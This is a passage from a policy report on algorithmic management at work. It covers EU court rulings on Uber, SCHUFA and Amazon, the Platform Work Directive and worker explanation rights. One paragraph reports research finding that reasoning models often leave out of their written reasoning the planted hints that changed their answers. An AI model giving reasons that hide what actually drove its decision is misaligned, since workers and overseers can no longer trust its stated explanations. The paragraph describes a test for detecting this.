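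Uber and Ola also argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and weaken their defenses against fraud. The court found that companies cannot use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). It also rejected the fraud argument, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. That title is mistaken, because the cases concerned data, not employment status.

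The security argument is stronger here than for a fixed warehouse quota, because a dishonest driver who knows the system ignores detours of up to two kilometers can take detours of 1.9 kilometers. A company could reduce this problem by telling an accused driver which trips looked suspicious and why, without revealing the exact threshold. The driver could then explain, for example, that a road was closed that day.

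The rulings gave the drivers a right to information but did not restore their accounts or lost income, and the information was slow to arrive. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision for two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK. It ordered Uber to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, Eurofound reports. At that rate, €584,000 covers nearly five months of delay. A full year would cost about €1.5 million, which a company of Uber's size might consider a fair price for keeping its fraud detection private. Public accounts do not make clear whether the two drivers ever received a complete explanation.

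### What counts as a decision and as an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, considered the same questions in two cases about credit scores. In the first, a German lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

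The Court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, neither the lender nor the agency would have to explain the score, because the lender didn't know how it was calculated and the agency could say that it had only given advice.

The SCHUFA ruling could matter a good deal at work because much management software produces a score or a list and leaves the last step to a person. If managers almost always act on the list, a worker could argue that the list is the decision. It is uncertain whether courts would extend the ruling that far. In the credit case, one company produced the score and another used it, which could have left people without an explanation from either. An employer that does both can't blame another company for a missing explanation.

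The second ruling, on February 27, 2025, concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun and Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data to reach that result. This settled the old argument in favor of explaining individual decisions. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough.

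Here is how that might work for a driver, with invented numbers. An app blocks any account with a fraud score above 80:

score = 5 × cancelled trips + 2 × detours

A driver with 14 cancelled trips and 8 detours scores 86. The company could explain that with two fewer cancellations, the score would have been 76 and the account would have stayed open. The driver could then check the 14 trips and find, for example, that passengers had cancelled three of them. A sentence about cancellations would still be clear to the driver in a real system with hundreds of inputs, where the formula would be useless.

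This kind of explanation is also incomplete. Three fewer detours would also have saved the account, but the company chooses which fact to mention and may pick the one that is harder to dispute. The driver does not learn whether 80 is a sensible limit, or whether cancelling trips has much to do with fraud. For a warehouse ranking, the equivalent would be telling a picker the week's cutoff, which may be higher the next week.

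The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a judge, who then weighs the two sides' interests in the individual case. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance. Detroit Edison had similarly offered to show its aptitude test to a psychologist. The European approach depends on regulators having the time and skill to examine a model, and a worker who needs an account restored this week may not be able to wait.

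### The regulator's case against Uber

A group can also complain to a regulator on drivers' behalf, so that each driver doesn't have to sue. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026.

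The Dutch privacy regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. There was a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions. A spokesman for the regulator said this kept drivers from properly understanding or challenging the deactivations (Newman, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*, 2026).

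Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Signs of fraud included detours the system judged unnecessary and trips it concluded a driver had accepted without meaning to complete. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 people in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

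The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers, which looks extreme, but that count covers only one of several years and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so it reflects the company's size more than the number of people harmed. Uber's best argument is that a short suspension pending review differs from dismissal, but even a few days can be serious for a driver who pays rent from that week's fares.

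Uber has stopped the practices, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data regulators. Uber has appealed, and the fine is not final. Six years passed between the French complaint and the decision, so many of the drivers have probably found other work. The fine goes to the state, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers get their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

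In December 2023, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it needlessly complicated for drivers to see their own records. Uber's app had a request form, but drivers had trouble finding and reading it, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*.

### Amazon's French warehouses

The CNIL's own case against Amazon was about whether an employer may collect certain measurements at all. CNIL inspectors visited two warehouses in November 2019, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar, which together had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, Amazon's French warehouse business, €32 million.

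The scanners supplied data for 43 quality indicators and for measures of productivity and inactivity. Amazon kept each worker's data for 31 days. Supervisors saw idle periods as blue bars on a dashboard, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal analysis of the decision. Workers could get an "awareness letter" if they had too much idle time or if their performance fell more than 10 percent from one week to the next, and disciplinary penalties sometimes followed.

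The CNIL objected to three indicators and to the storage of the data, for reasons given in its *Employee monitoring* (2024). On December 23, 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed the findings on all three indicators but agreed with the CNIL about storage. It cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national court rulings.

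| Measure | What Amazon recorded | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Stow machine gun" | Two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing items | Unlawful, because it tracked storage work to the second | Lawful, because it flags likely errors and sets no required speed |
| Idle time | Scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Unlawful, because workers might have to justify any interruption | Lawful, because it ignores shorter pauses and legal breaks |
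| Latency | Scanner inactive for one to ten minutes | Unlawful, for the same reason as idle time | Lawful, because it applies only just before and after breaks |
| Storage | All indicators for every worker for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive |

The first indicator flags people for scanning too fast, the opposite of a speed quota. A scan every 1.25 seconds would be 2,880 an hour, about eight times the highest storage rate that US workers reported to the Senate committee. Nobody shelves items that fast, so the indicator would mostly catch careless scans and tricks such as scanning one copy of a book ten times. Amazon said the indicator was meant to ensure that employees checked items for damage and handled them safely. The court accepted that purpose, and this looks like the weakest point in the CNIL's case.

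The inactivity measures are more troubling because workers may have to justify the pauses they record. The CNIL argued that supervisors could already see problems from other real-time data, and that weekly totals per worker were enough for appraisal and training. It accepted that Amazon's business could justify using scanners and did not challenge its high performance targets, but it objected to the continuous pressure on workers and noted that the monitoring gave Amazon an advantage over competitors. Judging by PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court looked more closely at when each indicator was triggered. A ten-minute alert and a check around breaks, considered separately, are easier to defend than a system under which workers can be questioned about almost any pause.

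Workers may have gained more from the case while it was pending than from its result. In response to the CNIL's findings, Amazon said it would switch off the speed signal and raise the idle-time alert from 10 minutes to 30, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon’s French Warehouses Fined Over Employee Surveillance*. It also promised to store data for 7 days instead of 31. Since the court has upheld the indicators, Amazon could apparently bring back the ten-minute alert. The ruling on storage gives it a reason to keep the shorter period.

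### Limiting a metric or explaining it

If a worker makes three 12-minute restroom trips in a shift, a system with an alert at ten consecutive minutes flags all three. The worker would learn from an explanation that the limit is ten minutes and that each trip exceeded it by two, which might help in an argument with a supervisor. If the employer raises the alert to 30 minutes, the system flags none of the trips, and the worker doesn't have to know that the rule exists, ask for data or confront anyone.

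The Wolters Kluwer analysis argues that the GDPR relies too much on individual rights, which help workers who are willing to challenge their superiors. It welcomes the French case because the regulator acted more like a labor inspector. Ride-hailing drivers could use individual rights partly because many had already lost their accounts and had less to fear, and because an organization handled their cases. A temporary warehouse worker hoping for another month of work has more to fear. Until April 2020, Amazon didn't make sure that French temporary workers received its privacy policy before it began collecting data from their scanners.

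The French decision limited what the employer could measure, but not how much work it could require. If a French picker is expected to handle 300 items an hour, a 12-minute restroom trip means 60 fewer items whether or not the system records it as idle time, and the shortfall still appears in the weekly total. AB 701 limits the required output itself by banning quotas that leave no time for the restroom.

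Limiting data can also remove evidence that workers need. The French authorities considered 31 days of detailed records too long for the uses Amazon had described, while Connecticut makes employers keep speed data for three years. If an employer deletes detailed records after seven days and a warning arrives on the tenth, as happened to some US workers, nobody can check which minutes the system counted. Weekly totals would remain, but they couldn't settle a dispute about a particular half hour. An employer could avoid the conflict by deleting routine records quickly and keeping those behind a warning until the time to challenge it has passed. The court objected that Amazon had kept every indicator for every worker without showing why it needed them, so this approach should be easier to defend.

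## Information rights for unions and the EU Platform Work Directive, 2021 to 2026

The Uber and Ola drivers relied on individual rights. A union or works council can ask for information on behalf of all workers, so no single worker has to annoy a manager by asking. Spain gave works councils a right to information about workplace algorithms in 2021. Italy gave unions a more detailed right in 2022 and narrowed it a year later. In 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, whose rules for app-based work go further than either country's law, but only four of the 27 member states had put them into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026.

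### Spain's works councils

In a 2020 case about the delivery company Glovo, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that food couriers were employees. A year later the government passed the "rider law", which presumes that couriers are employees if a platform manages them through an algorithm. The law also added a paragraph to the Workers' Statute, Spain's main employment law. It requires a company to tell its works council, which employees elect to represent them, the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions about working conditions, hiring or keeping a job.

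Despite the law's name, this right applies in every industry, so a works council at a Spanish warehouse could use it. It also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. If a warehouse warned the slowest 5 percent of its workers each week, the council could ask which workers the software compares, over what period and with what adjustments. It probably couldn't demand last week's cutoff, because that number is a result of the rules rather than one of the rules. The company also doesn't have to explain why it chose 5 percent.

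There appears to be no count of how often councils have used the right, and most of their requests, like workers' data requests in California, leave no public record. The clearest early use came through bargaining, when Just Eat's Spanish business signed an agreement with the country's two largest unions in December 2021 that included information about its algorithm.

The couriers who prompted the law gained less at first. Glovo, the largest delivery company, kept using self-employed couriers, the news site EUobserver reported. Self-employed people don't elect a works council, so Glovo had no council of couriers to inform. *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?*, published in Social Europe, found that one company had changed its operations without changing its control over couriers. A year after the law took effect, that company had received no penalty, though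 unions, inspectors and even middle managers knew what was happening. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

### Italy's one-word amendment

Italian unions had already shown that they could find a fault in an algorithm. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. A single courier who got worse shifts after a strike might have blamed bad luck, but a union could compare many couriers and see the pattern.

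Italy's transparency decree took effect in August 2022. It required employers to tell workers and their unions about automated systems that made decisions or supplied information used in hiring, assigning tasks, monitoring, evaluating or dismissing people. The required information included the system's purpose and logic, its main parameters, the arrangements for correcting errors, its accuracy and any potentially discriminatory effects. The decree also covered many workers who were not formally employees, such as freelance couriers for delivery companies.

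Unions belonging to CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, used the decree against Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, in lawsuits in Palermo and Turin. They argued that withholding the information obstructed union work, a claim that Italian courts can hear under a fast procedure. Both courts ruled for the unions in 2023 and ordered Foodinho to disclose how its systems worked.

In May 2023, while this litigation was under way, the government limited the duty to "fully" automated systems and exempted information protected as an industrial or commercial secret. The change addressed a reasonable complaint that the 2022 wording might require an employer to write a long technical notice about ordinary scheduling software that a manager consulted and often ignored.

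But the new wording makes evasion easier. Suppose software proposes 300 warnings a week and a manager approves each one after 20 seconds. With 100 minutes of review a week, the employer can argue that it no longer has to tell the union anything about the software. Employers can make the same argument about monitoring, since a supervisor nearly always looks at the results. If Amazon's managers review proposed warnings as Stephens described, its ranking system would probably fall outside the Italian duty.

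Judges can find that a human review was only a token one, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber. The Turin court ruled after the amendment and still treated Foodinho's system as fully automated. That is encouraging for unions, but assigning thousands of deliveries in real time is an easy case, because nobody could plausibly approve each one. Warnings and dismissals are harder, because a union would have to prove that the manager's review was a token one before it could get the information that would help to prove it.

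### Who must learn what under the directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting a worker, including decisions about assignments, pay, working time and suspension. A company therefore can't avoid the directive's requirements by adding a manager at the end of the process.

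The directive applies to digital labor platforms, which organize paid work for customers remotely, for example through an app, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It doesn't cover warehouse pickers. Most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees, which fixes the weakness that Glovo exposed in Spain.

For a decision-making system, the platform must disclose the kinds of decision it makes or supports, the categories of data it uses, and its main parameters and their "relative importance", including how a person's own data or behavior influences the result. It must also state the grounds on which it suspends accounts or refuses payment. For monitoring systems, it must disclose what it records, why, how and who receives the data. The level of detail and the timing depend on the recipient:

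| Recipient | Detail | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job applicants | Concise, about the systems used in recruitment | Before recruitment starts |
| Workers | Concise, about systems that directly affect them; full detail if they ask | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Full detail on all relevant systems | Before the platform uses a system, before such changes, and on request |
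| Authorities | Full detail | On request |

The directive might apply to a courier as follows, with invented numbers. An app offers each order to the courier with the highest score, which depends 60 percent on distance from the restaurant, 30 percent on how many recent offers the courier accepted and 10 percent on customer ratings. The platform would have to disclose the three parameters and at least roughly how much each one matters. A courier could then work out that refusing a badly paid order would reduce their future work more than one bad rating would. The directive doesn't clearly require the exact percentages, and it doesn't require the platform to justify counting refusals.

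Representatives would be better able to raise that objection, because they receive the detailed version before the platform uses the system. The California quota notice reaches workers after the employer has set the quota.

The directive also bans some uses of data, which protects workers without their having to contest anything. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work, or try to predict whether someone will join a union or strike.

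### Human oversight and review

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does similar harm. Platforms must have enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee their automated systems and override them, and can't punish those people for doing so. These conditions closely match what the Amsterdam appeal court found missing at Uber.

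The directive doesn't define "sufficient" staffing. If software flags 1,000 accounts a week and a fair look at each takes 20 minutes, the platform needs about 333 hours of reviewers' time, or roughly nine full-time people. Two reviewers would have only about four minutes per case. Inspectors could do this arithmetic without understanding the software, so it may be one of the easier ways to detect a token review.

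At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how decisions made or supported by their systems affect workers. If platforms find a high risk of discrimination or violations of workers' rights, they must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing or abandoning the system.

A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and must have access to a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons. For suspensions, refusals to pay and similarly serious decisions, the platform must supply written reasons without being asked, by the day the decision takes effect. The worker, or a representative in countries that allow it, can then request a review, and the platform must send a specific written reply within two weeks.

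Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that suggests how much such a review could matter. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. On those figures, roughly one respondent in seven had lost access to work for a time because of a mistake. Texas has different apps and laws from the EU, and deactivated workers may have been more likely to respond, but even half that rate would justify a review.

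The directive doesn't require a platform to keep a worker's account open while it reviews a suspension, so a driver who earns €1,200 a week could lose €2,400 before getting a reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't. But the platform must make the correction within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision", while it has two weeks from the worker's request to reply. A driver suspended on June 1 who asks for a review on June 10 could get the reply on June 24, nine days after the apparent deadline for correction. Courts may have to decide which date the correction period runs from.

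The review also takes place inside the company that made the decision. The contact person must have authority but doesn't have to be independent. The directive also requires countries to provide impartial dispute resolution and to ensure that courts can order platforms to hand over evidence, including confidential evidence. People who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online marketplaces don't get the explanation and review rights. That regulation has its own complaint rules for traders, and platforms may argue that it covers some of their self-employed workers.

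### Experts, consultation and pressure to work faster

Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before making decisions likely to introduce automated systems or substantially change them. The representatives can choose an expert to help them if they need one. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable fees.

Kermit Mead, the union engineer in the Fafnir case, had the company's records but still needed to time the jobs himself. Under the directive, an expert can examine the information the platform supplies, but has no express right to run test cases through the software. An expert who is told that distance counts most might want to enter two imaginary couriers who differ only in how often they have refused orders, and see which one gets the job. The platform could refuse to allow the test, though a court might order it to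 produce the results as evidence.

Only representatives of employees have the right to consultation and to an expert. Representatives of the self-employed get the detailed information and can request reviews where national law allows, but only to protect people's personal data. The word "workers" in the 250 threshold probably excludes the self-employed too, so a platform with 5,000 freelance couriers and 200 employees might not have to pay for the union's expert. The directive presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves that they are self-employed. This presumption therefore affects consultation and expert help as well as sick pay and the minimum wage.

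The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on employees or endanger their health, and requires platforms to assess the risk of accidents, stress and physical strain. This comes closer to regulating the pace of work than most of the US quota laws do, although AB 701's ban on quotas that leave no time for the restroom is more concrete. It is not yet clear how much pressure a court will consider undue.

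Enforcement is stronger than in most US states. Data protection authorities can fine platforms up to the highest GDPR level, €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, for breaking the rules on data, disclosure, oversight and review. National penalties for other violations must take account of the number of workers affected, whereas Minnesota counted Amazon's missing notice as one violation. Platforms must also give workers a private channel to contact each other and their representatives, which could replace some of the conversations warehouse workers have on the floor or in a break room.

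### Four countries out of 27

An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve. Until a country passes such a law, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although courts should interpret existing national law in line with it where they can.

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász 2026), a Hungarian summary of EUobserver's survey. Estonia did so with a Platform Work Act that covers drivers and couriers for companies such as Bolt and Wolt. Italy can no longer rely on its "fully automated" wording for platforms, because the directive also covers systems that only support a decision, but it can keep that wording for warehouses and other employers.

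Spain, the pioneer in 2021, was not among the four. About ten more countries had finished consulting or had published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive.

Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight other countries with no published draft on December 1, including Germany and Denmark, and France's labor minister had said that France would be late. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, had asked the federal government for a bill in September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Poland's draft had appeared by early November, according to Kowalik's *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (2026). The Czech draft would bring its main provisions into force on January 1, 2027,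 according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026).

The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the Commission responded on deadline day by urging countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take governments to the EU's Court of Justice, but past fines have been modest. Spain had to pay €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day (about €7 million a year) for missing the deadline on a directive about work and family life. A government that expects a fight with platforms, or within its own coalition, may find such a fine tolerable.

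Unions have also warned that some countries plan to weaken existing labor laws while implementing the directive (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The directive is not a valid reason to lower platform workers' existing protection, but a government could still lower it for other stated reasons, and a union would have to challenge that in court.

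### Proposals for every workplace

The Platform Work Directive leaves out people like warehouse workers, but the wider EU effort concerns them. The EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers before they use a "high-risk" AI system and to ensure human oversight, but it places fewer duties on employers than on the companies that supply the systems, according to *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Pape, 2026). Simple software that ranks pickers by items per hour may not count as AI.

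In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces, covering transparency, human oversight and consultation. The Commission promised a legislative act in response but left its content open until it had consulted unions and employers, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. The Commission ran the second round of that consultation from July to September 2026, as part of a package called the Quality Jobs Act. The stated aims included more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026).

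Unions want binding rules that keep a "human in control". BusinessEurope, the main employers' group, thinks job quality in Europe is generally good and warns that excessive regulation would hurt competitiveness. *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) reports that in late August it was still undecided whether the package would be one directive or several. At the end of November the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December.

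The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and governments had until December 2026 to apply it. At the same speed, if the Commission proposed comparable rights for warehouse workers at the end of 2026, workers would get them around the end of 2031, provided their governments were on time.

Meanwhile, these systems are spreading. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite an October 2026 survey of small and mid-sized EU companies in which 42 percent used AI or algorithmic management and 36 percent named performance monitoring as a current use. They argue that data protection isn't enough, because a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets. Amazon's French case supports their argument, since it did not change the company's performance targets.

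Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks before using a system, suspend harmful systems and remain responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, since a union that hears about it shortly before installation can change very little. Employers may object that bargaining would slow them down and make them lose the productivity gains. Aloisi and De Stefano's best evidence against this objection is an OECD experiment in which consultation with workers improved job quality without reducing those gains. But the experiment involved only three firms, all in Germany, where works councils are common and managers are used to them.

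### New South Wales makes workload a safety duty

The Australian state of New South Wales based its law on workplace safety instead of data or bargaining. In February 2026, its parliament passed an amendment to the state's Work Health and Safety Act that the government had introduced in November 2025. The amendment covers "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and ordinary software, so employers would gain little by arguing that their system isn't AI or that a manager makes the final decision.

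A business that allocates work through such a system must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that this doesn't endanger workers' health and safety. It must consider whether the system produces excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or leads to discrimination. Telling workers about a dangerous target doesn't satisfy the duty. The duty also applies if the business ranks workers instead of setting a quota, because it depends on the workload.

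Union officials who hold a safety entry permit and suspect a violation can require a business to help them access and inspect the relevant system. This may be more useful than a written description. If pickers said that the software gave them no time to recover between heavy items, an inspector could look at how it ordered the work and whether it allowed for weight. Business groups objected that unions would see confidential information and commercially valuable software, much as employers in the 1890s had objected to revealing piece-rate details.

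The inspection power depends on guidelines from the state's safety regulator, and it is unclear whether unions could use it by December 2026. The law also leaves regulators and courts to define "unreasonable". They could have the same difficulty as Washington's regulators, who failed to prove that Amazon's pace was hazardous. However, a union that can inspect the software should at least be able to establish what pace it sets.

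## Explanation and appeal when AI systems direct work, 2023 to 2026

An employer can easily write down a quota that a person chose. When a machine-learning model calculates a separate target for each worker and shift, the employer may not know why the target is 100 items an hour instead of 94, and it may be out of date the next day. New York City, California, Colorado and the EU have written rules for automated decisions at work. Only New York City's rules had produced results by December 2026, and they cover hiring and promotion, not the pace of work. The provisions elsewhere for explaining decisions to workers start in 2027.

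### Targets that nobody wrote

AI systems assign work at some large companies. Uber's software chooses a driver for each ride, and Foodinho's assigns deliveries to couriers. In October 2025 Amazon announced Project Eluna, an AI agent that uses past and live warehouse data to recommend where managers should move people before a bottleneck forms. Amazon planned a first trial in Tennessee that winter.

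It is hard to judge how many people work to targets set by learned models, because the October 2026 survey of smaller EU companies that Aloisi and De Stefano cite groups simple software with learned models.

An engineer who sets a standard leaves behind time studies and a formula that others can check, which is how Kermit Mead found the suspicious 90 percent multiplier at Fafnir. A trained model is harder to check because its training process finds whatever pattern best predicts past times, without anyone deciding, for example, that distance should count for less than weight. The pattern is stored in a large set of numerical parameters, and an engineer who reads them usually can't tell what it is. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web guide to the EU's main AI law, gives this as a reason for the law, since it is "often not possible" to find out why a system made a particular decision.

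If an employer retrains the model every month, a worker who disputes a March warning in May needs the March version. Connecticut makes employers keep speed data and quota notices for three years, but those records don't include the software that produced the target.

### What a worker learns from each kind of disclosure

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to explain a decision without describing the model. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change in the facts would have changed the result, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. The three wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. The EU's highest court later suggested that an explanation of roughly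 this kind could satisfy the GDPR.

To find a counterfactual, software searches for altered facts that minimize:

λ × (result for the altered facts − desired result)² + distance between the altered and real facts

The first term pushes the search toward the desired result, and the second keeps the altered facts close to the real ones. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the result.

Here is an invented example. A model sets a picker's target, in items an hour, and happens to behave like this formula:

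target = 100 − metres walked per item − 5 × kilograms per item + 0.3 × own average speed last month

The picker walked 20 metres per item, the items averaged 2 kilograms, and last month's average speed was 100 items an hour. The target was 100 − 20 − 10 + 30 = 100 items an hour. The picker handled 94 an hour and got a warning.

| Disclosure | What the picker learns | What the picker can do with it |
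| --- | --- | --- |
| Quota notice | The target was 100, and missing it leads to a warning | See a shortfall of 6 |
| 90 days of own speed data | The speed was 94, down from an average of 100 last month | Check the 94, but not see that last month's speed raised the target |
| Counterfactual about distance | The target would have been 94 at 26 metres per item | Check whether the system recorded the distance correctly |
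| Counterfactual about past speed | The target would have been 94 if last month's average had been 80 | Object that a slower colleague would have passed with the same work |

Even the notice is hard to produce in time. The distances and weights depend on which orders the picker draws, so the employer can't calculate the exact target until the shift ends. If the employer announced an estimate, the picker might meet it and still miss the real target.

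The counterfactual about past speed is the most revealing, because the model is penalizing the picker for having worked fast in the past. Whether the picker hears about it depends on how the employer measures "distance" in the search. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that input normally varies. Suppose that metres per item typically vary by 2, kilograms by 0.4 and monthly speeds by 10:

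- distance: 6 ÷ 2 = 3
- weight: 1.2 ÷ 0.4 = 3
- past speed: 20 ÷ 10 = 2

The search would pick past speed because it needs the smallest change. But if an employer limited the search to facts about the shift itself, the explanation would mention only distance or weight. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, which would make the choice of what to search harder to exploit.

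Retraining can also make the advice outdated. If it raised the weight on past speed from 0.3 to 0.35 and changed nothing else, the target would be 105, and a picker who had sped up to 100 would still get a warning.

None of these disclosures explains why past speed should count. The employer might have a reason, such as that experienced pickers can safely do more, or it might only know that the input improved the predictions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes a related argument about credit scores, finding the usual methods of generating explanations inadequate for legal purposes and calling for "justifiable AI" instead. For a picker, that would presumably mean a justification of the target itself.

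### Whether the explanation names the real cause

An explanation is faithful if the factor it names caused the result. The company in the example gets its counterfactuals by rerunning the model with one input changed, so they are faithful to the model, but only if the company reruns the version that produced the warning.

A language model can write a plausible reason that omits what changed its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, it had evidently used the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Both models are now well behind the best ones, and exam questions with planted hints are not staffing decisions,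 so the percentages may not carry over.

Suppose an employer has a language model read a worker's file and recommend whether to issue a warning. The file shows that the worker completed 94 items against a target of 100 and complained about the quota last month. The written reason would probably cite the six missing items whether or not the complaint affected the recommendation. An inspector could test this by running the file through the model many times with and without the record of the complaint. If the model recommended a warning in 90 of 100 runs with the record and 60 of 100 without it, the complaint clearly affected the recommendation.

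A worker can't run that test without access to the system. California's presumption of retaliation handles this problem more simply by requiring the employer to prove that it had another reason. The employer would find that hard to prove with only an explanation generated by the model.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how language models justify decisions about people from different demographic groups. A union or regulator could use its method, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. But two groups could receive equally clear explanations that are both wrong. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes standard documents to accompany explanation methods, partly to help employers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A card useful to the picker would identify the model version and describe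 how the company chose which counterfactual to give.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that screens job candidates or employees up for promotion. Since July 2023, employers have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). Penalties start at $500.

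The audit reports an "impact ratio", a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, the rates are 40 and 30 percent, and the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a passing ratio or entitle rejected candidates to learn why the tool scored them as it did.

Employers published only nineteen audits in the first six months, according to research cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

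Those percentages are not compliance rates, because many of the 391 employers may not have used a covered tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it override a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and one that decides they aren't has no audit to publish. An applicant who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law, is exempt or doesn't use such software. California's Labor Commissioner faced the same uncertainty about warehouses that didn't reply to its letters, but it could visit them.

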